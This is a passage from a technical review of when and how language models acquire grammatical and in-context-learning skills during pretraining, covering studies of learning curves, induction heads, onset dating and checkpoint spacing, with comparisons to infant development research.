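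If a model followed each of these rules perfectly, its scores would be:

| Sentence | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete is | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The athletes are | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The athlete near the bike is | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The athlete near the bikes is | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The athletes near the bike are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
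| The athletes near the bikes are | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 67% | 100% |

Moving from the first rule to the second raises the average by 17 points, even though accuracy on one type of sentence drops from 100% to zero. Real models changed in the same directions, but less completely. The pattern was reversed for most other verbs, because the plural form ("admire") is more common in the training text than the singular ("admires").

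Accuracy on "The athlete near the bikes is" was high at the earliest checkpoints, fell sharply between about steps 128 and 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1.1 billion tokens), and later rose again. An 80% threshold would put the onset date in the first few checkpoints, when the model was choosing "is" regardless of the subject. That date would miss both the fall and the recovery, the only part of the curve where the model was learning to use the subject.

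Comparing dates would be even more misleading. "The athletes near the bike are" tests the same rule, but its curve began near zero, so its date would be much later. Someone with only the two dates might conclude that the models learned agreement for singular subjects long before plural ones. Dating each curve by its last upward crossing, as Picozzi did for facts, would avoid this error by putting the singular date in the recovery. It would still leave out the early success and the fall, which are the evidence that the model had first relied on a different rule.

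Michaelov and Arnett describe the study as exploratory. It covers one rule of English. The patterns were less stable in the smaller models and varied somewhat between seeds. Still, the proposed sequence fits the wider finding by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen that models first predict common words and then depend more on the preceding words.

### U-shaped curves in Chinese

Competition between preferences also seems to explain some U-shaped curves. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ZhoBLiMP, a Chinese counterpart of BLiMP with 118 tests in 15 groups. (This is not the team behind the 91 tasks.) They trained models of five sizes on 3 billion tokens of Chinese books, with three seeds per size. Accuracy dipped and then recovered in at least four groups of tests, including the one for *ba*, a word that lets the object come before the verb.

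A curve that only rises can't represent such a dip, so they added a second part to their formula:

F(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) exp(−αn^β) − k · u / (1 + u²), with u = (n − n₀)/s.

Here n is the amount of training, P₀ and P∞ are the starting and final scores, and α and β set the speed and shape of the rise. The last term raises the curve by up to k/2 shortly before n₀ and lowers it by up to k/2 shortly after, so k gives the size of the dip and s gives its width.

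To find the cause of one dip, Liu, Shen and colleagues split the sentences in a single test into two parts. The acceptable sentence means "That man will do what?" and the unacceptable one "Any man will do what?" The probability of each sentence is the probability of its subject times the probability of the rest given that subject, so the preference between the sentences can also be split:

preference for the sentence = preference for its subject + preference for the rest.

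The 410-million-parameter model first developed a preference for "any man", while the rest of the sentence made no difference, so accuracy fell. "Any man" becomes unacceptable only when the question word comes at the end. Accuracy rose when the model began, at around 100 million tokens, to favour "that man", and then also to give the rest of the sentence a higher probability after "that man" than after "any man".

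Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns within phrases before they learn how distant parts of a sentence fit together. This is plausible, but they traced only one test in one model size. Their analysis also shows that some of the recovery came from the new preference for "that man", which would raise the score even if the model had learned nothing about questions. The published curves average over five model sizes and three seeds, so dips that occurred at different times will look shallower than in any single run.

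### How often the text contains the construction

A model can rely on a shortcut instead of the correct rule because its training text has too few examples of that rule. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. Their initial model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens of web text for 20 epochs, scored below chance on nine BLiMP tests. For each of these tests, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with generated documents containing about 3,000 sentences of the relevant kind.

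Scores rose on eight of the nine tests. Each of the nine models also serves as a comparison for the tests that its added text did not target.

| Test | Ordinary web text | Added text aimed at other tests | Added text aimed at this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" in sentences with "only" | 20.9% | 26.1% to 45.4% | 69.4% |
| "There" with words such as "every" | 23.4% | 6.5% to 21.8% | 51.8% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 37.2% | 28.1% to 50.8% | 78.9% |
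| "Herself" after a clause with another noun | 49.0% | 44.9% to 51.9% | 46.0% |

The largest gain, from 20.9% to 69.4%, was on the test with "only", where "ever" is acceptable only if "only" applies to the right part of the sentence. About half of this gain may have another cause, because text aimed at an unrelated test also raised the score to 45.4%. The result for "It's herself who Karen criticized" is more convincing, because no other added text came close to its score of 78.9%, and just 30 example sentences raised the score to 72.3%.

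This second test also has one of the clearest examples of a score that rises and then declines. When Renduchintala and Bhatia trained the same design on up to 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text, its accuracy improved early and then gradually fell to 36.2%. Training on far more ordinary text didn't fix the problem. SmolLM2, a model of similar size, scored 33.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 49.6%.

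Rarity in the text is therefore a good explanation for the low final score, but the experiment provides only indirect evidence about the decline because the researchers compared final scores with and without the added sentences, not whole curves. The added sentences also followed the same pattern as the test, so the model may have learned a familiar word order rather than the rule about reflexives. Rarity doesn't explain everything, since the fourth test in the table did not improve with any amount of added text that the researchers tried.

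Nishat and colleagues found similarly uneven effects with puzzles. Training Qwen3-1.7B on 193 puzzle types instead of 60 raised its accuracy on the same 50 types from 39.3% to 51.6%. The gain came from 19 of them, while accuracy fell on one type where the model had been strong. Many types also remained easy or hard when each had ten times as many training examples.

### Model size and the design of the test

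Model size affects the mix of curve shapes as well as the final score. The Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the shift from S-shaped curves in the smallest to power laws in the largest is good evidence of this, apart from the problem of checkpoint spacing. The comparison with the Llama models is less clear, because they differ from Pythia in both size and training text. An 11-million-parameter Llama model reached 71% on BLiMP after 100 million tokens, while the 14-million-parameter Pythia reached only 65% after 300 billion. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that the Llama models' more varied training text may have helped.

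In the larger Pythia models, 15% to 20% of the learning curves were still irregular, often on the same tests that were erratic in the small ones. In Chinese, overall accuracy hardly improved beyond 410 million parameters, but it kept rising with model size on some groups of tests. On quantifiers, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models rose from 31.5% at 500 million parameters to 71.2% at 32 billion.

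Some curve shapes depend more on how researchers built the test. Michaelov and Arnett found that performance on verbs such as "admires", which the tokenizer splits in two, went through the same stages as performance on other verbs, but generally later and with a smaller drop. A likely reason is that the model has to look further back to connect the ending with the noun. A model can therefore appear to learn the same rule at different points in training, depending on how the tokenizer divides the words in the test sentences.

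A model can solve one BLiMP test without any grammar. The test's acceptable sentences have an ordinary pronoun where the unacceptable ones have a reflexive such as "herself". In one large collection of web text, "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself", so a model that has learned only word frequencies gets nearly every pair right. Bunzeck and Zarrieß found almost perfect, stable curves on this test, while Choshen and colleagues list it among the tests where performance started strong and then declined. Such a decline could mean that the model had begun to use the rest of the sentence as well as word frequency. An onset date in the first few checkpoints would show when the model learned which pronouns are common.

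## Several measurements of one skill during the same training run

A high score on a grammar test doesn't show which strategy the model used. One remedy is to use a test on which two strategies give different answers, and to take several measurements at every checkpoint. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Copying to Composition* for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt without further training. Depending on the measurement, they found that the same skill emerged in the same run at anywhere from 11 billion to 3.6 trillion training tokens.

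### A made-up word with two plausible answers

Each prompt sets out a small invented language in which endings mark, for example, size and number.

| Line in the prompt | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | "Small" adds -il |
| big trum = trum-or | "Big" adds -or |
| one fen = fen-um | "One" adds -um |
| many pab = pab-nak | "Many" adds -nak |
| small one gib = gib-il-um | The size ending comes first |
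| small many vok = vok-il-nak | The same order again |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | The nearest example to the question |
| big many wug = | The question |

Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak. A model that copies the nearest example and only swaps in the new word will write wug-or-um, which is wrong because -um means "one". The words, the endings and the missing combination change with every prompt, so no model can have memorised the answer.

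Yang and colleagues compared the two answers by the margin

m = ln p(correct form) − ln p(copied form),

which is positive when the model gives the correct form the higher probability. They also checked whether the correct form ranked first among the four possible pairs of endings, and whether the model wrote it when it had no options to choose from. Chance is 25%, but a model that always copies scores zero, so accuracy on this test can start well below chance.

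The blocking test shows which part of the prompt the margin depends on. The researchers stop the model from attending to chosen words when it produces the answer, leave the text itself in place, and record how far m moves. They do this for the ending -um in the nearest example, and separately for "many", the value the question asks for. The balance between the two is

D = |change in m from blocking the nearest ending| − |change in m from blocking the requested value|.

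A positive D means that the nearest example affects the answer more than the question does, and a negative D means the reverse. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model has a margin m of about −2.1, so it assigns the copied form roughly eight times the probability of the correct one. Blocking the nearest ending raises m to 2.6, so the correct form becomes more probable. Qwen3-8B normally has a margin of 8.9, but blocking the requested value lowers it to −1.5, which makes the copied form more probable. Blocking unrelated lines changes m by about 0.2 or less.

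Among 17 finished models, six strongly preferred the copied form, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the split, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia prefers the copied form and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 does not.

### The dates for OLMo-2-7B

Yang and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through pretraining. The change of control happened between two checkpoints. Each of the other dates is the point in training where a fitted curve crosses a threshold.

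| Measurement | Threshold | Tokens when OLMo-2-7B reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the new word at the start of its answer | 85% | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first feature alone | 70% | 76 billion |
| Writes a combination that the prompt has shown | 50% | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second feature alone | 70% | 338 billion |
| Control passes from the nearest ending to the requested value | D = 0 | between 336 and 630 billion |
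| Ranks the missing form first of four | 25% (chance) | 1,464 billion |
| Writes the missing form unaided | 15% | 3,586 billion |

The model could handle each ending separately more than a trillion tokens before the point where four-choice accuracy alone would suggest the skill appeared, at about 1.5 trillion tokens. By that point, its answers had also come to depend more on the question than on the nearest example.

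The thresholds range from 15% to 85%, so the exact gaps between dates are somewhat arbitrary. The finding that the parts come before the combination still holds, because the parts had to pass the higher thresholds. If everything had to reach 70%, the missing form would have no date, because at the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model ranked it first on 53% of prompts and wrote it on 17%.

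The order of the last two rows is less informative because a model that writes a form almost always ranks it above the alternatives too. At equal thresholds, writing will therefore nearly always come later. The released model, which had extra training after this stage, wrote the correct form on 30% of prompts. On 63% it stopped after a single ending, as the one-feature lines in the prompt do, so much of the delay in writing may come from answers that are too short.

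The blocking test also adds less information than the table suggests. At the 630-billion checkpoint, where D was first negative, the average preference between the two answers had also just shifted to the correct form. In this run, a continuous score for the answers would have shown the change at the same time, without any intervention on attention. Accuracy did not show it because the correct form also has to score higher than the two remaining candidates.

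### Other questions and other runs

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 320 new prompts. The change of control fell in the same interval, but the four-choice date moved to 1.79 trillion tokens, outside the 95% interval of the first estimate (1.27 to 1.675 trillion). The order did not change, because both dates are far later than 630 billion tokens, but the repeated test would not have supported a claim that depended on a 20% difference.

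Changing the format had a much larger effect. In one version, short codes replaced the endings and the made-up word was removed. The same OLMo-2-7B run passed the four-choice threshold at 143 billion tokens and the writing threshold at 131 billion, about 10 and 27 times earlier than before. Writing came first only because its threshold is lower, and the two uncertainty intervals overlap widely. The change of control appeared at 168 billion tokens, too close to the point where accuracy passed its threshold to tell which came first. The model also learned to write the missing combinations before the shown ones, which reached their threshold only at 815 billion tokens.

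The rule and the training run were the same in both versions, so something about the made-up-word format must cause the long delay. Tokenization can matter just as much. In a version with real Southern Quechua noun endings, several models ranked the correct form first on at least 83% of prompts when each ending was a separate token. In standard spelling, where the tokenizer often merges an ending with part of the noun, eight of the ten models did so on 10% or fewer.

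The researchers also followed sixteen other training runs. Seven runs, including OLMo-2-7B, ended above chance on the four-choice test. The table gives the first tested checkpoint past each threshold.

| Run | Requested value has more control | Correct form preferred to the copy | Four-choice accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
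| Comma | 545 billion | 818 billion | 818 billion |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion, then reverses | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| OLMo-7B (April 2024) | 838 billion, unsettled until 2.3 trillion | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| Marin-8B | by 2.7 trillion | by 2.7 trillion | by 2.7 trillion |

Only OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, met all six of Yang and colleagues' criteria for the order. In OLMo-2-13B, D changed sign three times. In the 2024 OLMo run, D settled below zero only after the fitted accuracy curve had crossed chance at 1.6 trillion tokens. Marin's first public checkpoint was already past every threshold, so the order in that run is unknown. The other ten runs ended below chance, and the requested value never gained lasting control in any of them, so their dates for composition are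 censored.

Direct training on the task removed the order. Yang and colleagues finetuned the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on prompts that asked for missing combinations. Accuracy passed chance at step 10 or 20, and D turned negative at step 20, although they had predicted that control would change at least 250 steps before accuracy rose. A model can therefore learn to answer correctly without first spending a long period under the control of the question.

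In several pretraining runs, models could handle the parts of this made-up-word task and had begun to rely on the question while their accuracy was still below chance. By the end of all seven successful runs, the question controlled the model's answers. The length of the delay changes with the format, so it does not generalise, and neither does the full order of the stages. A single onset date for "in-context learning" would be meaningless here, because two versions of one rule put it at 143 billion and 1,464 billion tokens in the same model.

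### Earlier signals, predictors and causes

The change of control came before the rise in accuracy in some runs, but this alone doesn't show that it is a useful warning or a cause. One run is enough to show that a signal comes earlier, but showing that it predicts a skill also requires runs in which the skill never appears, because a signal that occurs in every run can't be used to distinguish success from failure. Howe's forecasts of induction met this requirement because they included runs in which the model could not acquire the skill.

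Testing whether a signal causes a skill requires changing the signal and observing what happens to the skill. Blocking attention in a finished checkpoint, or copying attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints, shows what a checkpoint relies on when it answers. But testing whether a model needs a component to learn the skill requires intervening during training.

Yang and colleagues carried out such an intervention on SmolLM2, a small public model. They continued training it while penalising the ten attention heads that most favoured copying for attending to the nearest ending. Those heads' attention to the ending fell from about 0.3 to below 0.01. At the end, the model gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, with about 56% of the combined total going to the copy. But it never wrote the missing form, so weakening copying did not produce the ability to combine endings.

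Other copies of the model improved with practice. In 3% of their training text, endings were defined and then used to answer questions. After a billion tokens, these copies wrote the missing form on 65% to 84% of prompts. Results were similar whether or not the practice questions required combinations missing from the examples, so the models probably benefited from practice in looking up temporary definitions. However, the practice documents had the same form as the test, so this result doesn't explain how a model learns the skill from ordinary text. Separate exercises in following invented labels raised a larger SmolLM2's accuracy on one question-classification test by 17.6 points but didn't change its score on the made-up-word task.

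### Induction heads

The best-known internal signal is the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

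In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads contribute to in-context learning. A one-layer transformer can't normally form these heads, and its in-context learning hardly improves. When they altered the design so that one layer could form them, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning. They described their evidence for large models as correlational. They had only about 15 checkpoints for each of those models, and they warned that some other change might produce both the heads and the improvement.

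Later work showed that the measure used in 2022 differs from what people usually mean by in-context learning, which is the ability to do a new task after a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this ability in 12 models and found that it depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models.

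Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, while the reverse never happened. They suggest that copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by giving a model much less reason to copy: they left a token out of the loss whenever it could be predicted by repeating an earlier pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect (93.5%).

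The model nevertheless learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after examples with Greece and China. On 34 such tasks, with the correct answer kept out of the examples, it averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. Both began to improve at similar times, although only the normal model went through the sudden change in loss, so that change is not necessary for this kind of in-context learning. Some weaker induction heads still formed, so the experiment can't show that the skill develops without any.

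In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held selected parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training and identified three interacting components that together produce the sudden formation of induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time these heads take to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it about four times as long. In the formula that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fitted to ordinary pretraining, the heads form after fewer training steps when sequences are longer, so the simplified result can't be used to predict when they form in real models.

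### Syntax in BERT

The clearest intervention on a grammatical signal comes from BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, measured how often its attention heads connect words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. To date a sudden change they used no threshold. They took the point where a curve f bends upwards most sharply:

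the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. This needs no target score, but it returns a date for any curve, however smooth, so someone still has to judge whether the bend is sharp. In all three of their runs it was. Attention to related words rose abruptly, and accuracy on BLiMP started to climb soon afterwards. The jumps remained under continuous scores.

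Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalised attention to related words.

| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

The penalty lowered the grammar score, which is good evidence that this attention helps a model learn grammar. But the penalised models still scored 17 points above guessing, compared with 24 for normal training, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the attention necessary. The penalty also made the models worse at filling in words generally, and part of the loss in grammar may come from that. Rewarding the attention left the grammar score unchanged.

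The strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with performance across runs with different seeds. A component can contribute to a skill even if its strength doesn't predict which run will do best, for example because every normal run has enough of it.

### Jumps hidden inside a smooth loss

Chen and colleagues knew which structure to look for. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, wanted to find sudden changes without naming the skill in advance. They followed the loss on each example separately and also divided it by the direction in which the network's weights had moved. For one example, with g the gradient of its loss and Δθ the movement of the weights between two checkpoints, the change in loss is approximately

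Σ (g · b)(Δθ · b),

summed over a set of perpendicular directions b. (The full method adds a correction for curvature.) If movement in one direction lowers the loss on an example by 0.3 while movement in another raises it by 0.2, the ordinary curve shows a fall of only 0.1.

The method was tested on a three-layer transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Examples with similar ordinary loss curves mostly shared a digit position, such as the thousands. These groups did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column, since only 51.4% of the examples in the best group involved a carry. After the division by direction, the best group reached 97.3%, and 35.5% of all groups had a sudden change after the ordinary loss had levelled off. The 97.3% figure is somewhat inflated, because the method regroups the examples for every direction and so has many more chances to produce one pure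 group.

In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the groups included "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two groups moved in opposite directions, much as some BLiMP tests do.

These results support Michaud and colleagues' idea that a smooth average loss can hide sharper changes. But a sudden change along one direction is a calculated share of a larger movement, because training moves the weights in all directions at once. The model's answers need not change suddenly at the same time. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps in the addition experiment, so it would not work unmodified on the public checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo.

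Other claims of hidden jumps rest on much weaker evidence. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained one network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. They counted the real words and non-words in its output, measured word lengths, and found a sudden change that the loss curve did not show. They call this a phase transition, by analogy with water turning to steam. However, these measures describe only the text the network wrote, not its internal state. The count of correct words can also jump for the same reason as an exact-match score, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

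### An early signal that appears everywhere

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for a general warning sign in the way networks represent their inputs. The measure, called RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a set of internal states really uses. If the shares of variation along the different directions are s₁, s₂ and so on, adding up to 1, then

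RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

Billa trained networks of six sizes on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. RankMe estimates how many dimensions a network's internal representations use. Its value is 10 when ten dimensions have equal shares and close to 1 when a single dimension dominates. RankMe fell steeply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. On hard tasks, accuracy reached 50% only after RankMe's low point.

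Much of this order follows from how Billa defined a hard task. Tasks counted as hard if networks learned them late, typically after thousands of steps, so anything that happens in the first 1,000 steps will come before them. The result also depends on the threshold for learning. Billa recalculated it using the log-probability of the correct answer, counting a task as learned when this had completed a set fraction of its total rise, and tried different fractions. These are the figures for the 85-million-parameter network.

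| Task counts as learned when | Typical accuracy at that point | Hard tasks on which the low point came first |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability has made 25% of its rise | 0–10% | 0% |
| 50% of its rise | 0–15% | 22% |
| 75% of its rise | 30–65% | 78% |
| 90% of its rise | 50–90% | 100% |

Billa reasonably prefers the later thresholds, because at the earlier ones the network can't yet do the task. But the table shows that the low point comes before the network performs usefully, and often after its answers have begun to improve.

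Billa also trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal states, and it could often find the correct next token before the network could give the correct answer. Part of this gap arises because the classifier was scored on single tokens and the network on whole answers. On multiplication, the classifier got 76% of tokens right and the smallest network got 44% of answers right. If errors are independent, 76% per token gives 44% on three-digit answers (0.76³). But scoring can't explain the whole gap. On copying five tokens, the classifier's 81% would correspond to 35% of whole answers, and the network got none right.

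In Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, Billa found that RankMe gave an early signal for one difficult task, puzzles about putting items in order. RankMe reached its low point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. Billa puts the gap between signal and skill at about 49,000 steps, apparently counting from RankMe's recovery to the checkpoint at 24%. On seven standard benchmarks, which cover skills such as factual recall and simple arithmetic, RankMe fell and recovered in the same way but gave no early signal. Billa had expected this, reasoning that these tests are easy for the model.

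The 410-million-parameter Pythia had almost the same early fall and recovery on the puzzles, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. The signal was therefore visible in both models at step 1,000, although only the larger one went on to solve half the puzzles. In the smaller networks, RankMe separated easy tasks from hard ones but did not predict the order in which a network learned the tasks within either group.

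Billa also froze one of the two layers in the smallest network for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer made it appear 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it, and Billa concluded that the experiment gives no reliable evidence of a cause.

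## Checkpoint spacing, curve fitting and the evidence for a developmental claim

Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps between an early signal and a skill in Pythia. The skill could have appeared anywhere between the checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 50,000, so the gap may have been as short as 9,000 steps. Every onset date has this uncertainty, as does every claim about how suddenly a skill appeared. Developmental psychologists who see a child once a month face the same problem, and they have measured how much it matters.

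### Infants observed every day

In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) asked the parents of 11 infants to note each day which of 32 motor skills the child had performed, such as crawling or standing for three seconds without support. The records covered about a year of each child's first 18 months and gave 261 usable series, each following one skill in one infant. The researchers then deleted days to simulate visits at intervals of 2 to 31 days, and filled each gap by repeating the last observation.

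| Time between observations | Series that look like a single step | Average number of changes between "absent" and "present" | Average error in onset age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16% | 11.7 | 4.3 days |
| 1 week | 59% | 2.5 | 6.3 days |
| 1 month | 93% | 1.2 | 15.1 days |

One infant's ability to stand came and went 21 times over several weeks, while another infant began standing one day and stood every day after that. When observations were two weeks apart, the two infants' records looked the same.

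The error of 4.3 days in the first row arose because Adolph and colleagues shuffled the days within each fortnight to get more test cases, not because observation was sparse. The monthly errors are mostly delays, and much of the delay follows from the rule for filling gaps. If a skill appears overnight and someone checks every 30 days, they will record it 14.5 days late on average. Dating a model's skill by the first tested checkpoint above a threshold has the same bias. With checkpoints 50 billion tokens apart, the date for a rising curve will be about 25 billion tokens too late on average. This hardly affects a ranking of skills within one model, but it affects comparisons between models tested at different spacings.

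For skills that wavered, the researchers needed a rule for when the skill had arrived. They kept a running total,

A(t) = E(t) + 0.8 · A(t − 1),

where E(t) is 1 on days when the infant performed the skill and 0 otherwise. The total can't exceed 5. Once it passed 3.75, they traced it back to its preceding low point and took that as the onset. Starting from zero, this takes seven successful days in a row, but a child who misses a day loses only part of the total. A rule that demands several consecutive successes would start again from nothing.

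Some of the wavering could be noise. If a child has fully acquired a skill but shows it on only 95% of days, a record of 100 days will still contain about ten changes. Adolph and colleagues reply that 94% of the series eventually settled into daily performance. They think the infants were working near the limit of their ability, so their best effort passed the criterion on some days and missed it on others. A model whose accuracy fluctuates around a threshold would produce the same kind of record.

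Infrequent measurement can make a quantity that changes in jumps appear to change smoothly. An infant can grow 1.65 centimetres in a day and then not at all for days or weeks, but measurements every three months give the smooth curve of a standard growth chart. Widely spaced checkpoints can likewise smooth over jumps and dips in a language model's benchmark average, although they tend to make success on a single prompt look more sudden than it was.

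No formula gives the right checkpoint spacing in advance. Engineers can calculate how often to sample a sound because they know the highest frequency they need to capture, but nobody knows beforehand how quickly a developing skill will change. Adolph and Robinson (2011), in *Sampling Development*, recommend a coarse survey followed by dense observation of the period of change. The dense observation should start well before the apparent onset, because sparse sampling tends to make the onset look later than it was. Networks are easier to test repeatedly than infants, because a child can learn from the test but a saved checkpoint doesn't change. A developer who has kept the full training state can also rerun part of training and save checkpoints more often, although Ootani's experiments show that a rerun may not reproduce the original exactly.

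### The vocabulary spurt

Even daily records don't establish the shape of a learning curve. Many psychologists believed that children learn words slowly until they know about 50, then switch to a faster stage. They linked this spurt to mental changes such as the discovery that things have names. To detect it, they usually set a threshold, such as ten new words in two and a half weeks. An influential 1990 study used that method and found a spurt in 13 of 18 children.

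*Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (Ganger and Brent, 2004) points out that every child must eventually pass such a threshold to know 60,000 words by the age of 18. A child whose rate of word learning rises steadily will pass it, and so will one whose rate rises briefly, for example after a trip to the zoo. Ganger and Brent therefore fitted two curves with the same number of parameters to each child's rate of learning: a logistic, which has a rapid transition from a slow stage to a fast one, and a quadratic, which can speed up but has no such transition. The logistic curve was clearly the better fit for only 5 of the 38 children.

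Their measure of "clearly better" was a likelihood ratio of at least 100 to 1, where

likelihood ratio = (typical error of the quadratic / typical error of the logistic)ⁿ

and n is the number of data points. With 90 independent points, the quadratic's error has to be only 5% larger for the ratio to reach 100. But Ganger and Brent had averaged the learning rate over nine words at a time, so neighbouring points shared most of their data. If 90 points contain only about ten points' worth of independent information, the error would have to be 58% larger. A stricter test would probably leave even fewer spurts. The same caution applies to checkpoints scored on the same questions, because their errors are also related.

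The curve fitting was less reliable. For seven of the first group of 20 children, the logistic curve explained none of the variation, although the quadratic explained up to 68% of it. For one child, the program put the transition at minus 370 words. The program had probably converged on a poor solution, since a logistic curve can follow a steady rise fairly well. These failures weaken the comparison of the two curves, but they don't make the threshold method valid, because it could not have distinguished a spurt from a steady rise in any child.

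Vocabulary growth can also accelerate without any change in the learner. The Register (2007) reported simulations by the psychologist Bob McMurray in which vocabulary growth always accelerated if children learned many words at once and there were more moderate or hard words than easy ones. The growth curve bends upwards for as long as more words are completed each week than the week before, which can happen even if the child's progress on each word never speeds up.

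Assuming a simple trend with age is also unsafe. *Estimating age‐related change in infants' linguistic and cognitive development using (meta‐)meta‐analysis* (Cao, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) combined published results on 25 phenomena in infancy and found that most effects did not change meaningfully with age, although researchers often assume linear growth. The paper tested four explanations, and none accounted for theeffect: selection of the youngest infants, methods adapted for older ones, change in only some conditions, and growth that starts after infancy. Infants obviously develop, so the flat trends more likely reflect the use of effect sizes from many laboratories than a lack of development. Cao and colleagues call for uniform measurement across ages. For models, this means using the same questions, prompt and scoring rule at every checkpoint.

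### How many checkpoints a rise needs

A logistic curve with rate k climbs from 10% to 90% of its range over a horizontal distance of 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.39/k. Suppose a skill goes from 0% to 100% with its midpoint at 100 billion tokens and a steep rate of k = 40 per factor of ten in tokens. It then climbs from 10% to 90% between about 88 and 113 billion tokens, which is 0.11 factors of ten.

With checkpoints at 75 and 125 billion tokens, the scores are 0.7% and 98%, which a researcher could not distinguish from a single jump. With checkpoints at 50, 100 and 150 billion, the scores are 0%, 50% and almost 100%. The middle score rules out a single jump from 0% to 100%, but a straight line or two smaller jumps would fit equally well. With either set of checkpoints, the researcher can only put an upper limit on how long the rise took.

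Pythia's later checkpoints, about 2.1 billion tokens apart, would provide 12 scores during this climb. But if the same curve had its midpoint at 5 billion tokens, the climb would take only 1.3 billion tokens and could fall between two checkpoints. Evenly spaced checkpoints therefore show late changes in more detail than early ones. Spacing checkpoints by a constant factor shows both in the same detail.

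Widely spaced checkpoints can hide the order in which two changes occur. Yang and colleagues finetuned Pythia on their made-up-word task and first tested it every 250 steps. Accuracy and the change of control had both passed their thresholds by the first test. A second analysis, with tests every 10 steps, showed that accuracy rose at the same time as the change of control or slightly earlier.

For gradual skills, the number of test questions often limits the precision of the date more than checkpoint spacing does. At 50% accuracy, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. The error in the date is this figure divided by the slope of the curve, which is k/4 at the midpoint. For k = 40, the error is only about 1%, far smaller than most gaps between checkpoints, so more checkpoints would make the date more precise. The error is about 12% for k = 4 and nearly 60% for k = 1, and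 dating a skill that gradual more precisely requires more questions.

### How the axes change the shape

The two hypothetical models below both reach 100% at 300 billion tokens. One gains the same amount per token, and the other gains the same amount each time its training increases tenfold.

| Tokens | Equal gain per token | Equal gain per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 0.1% | 0% |
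| 3 billion | 1% | 33% |
| 30 billion | 10% | 67% |
| 300 billion | 100% | 100% |

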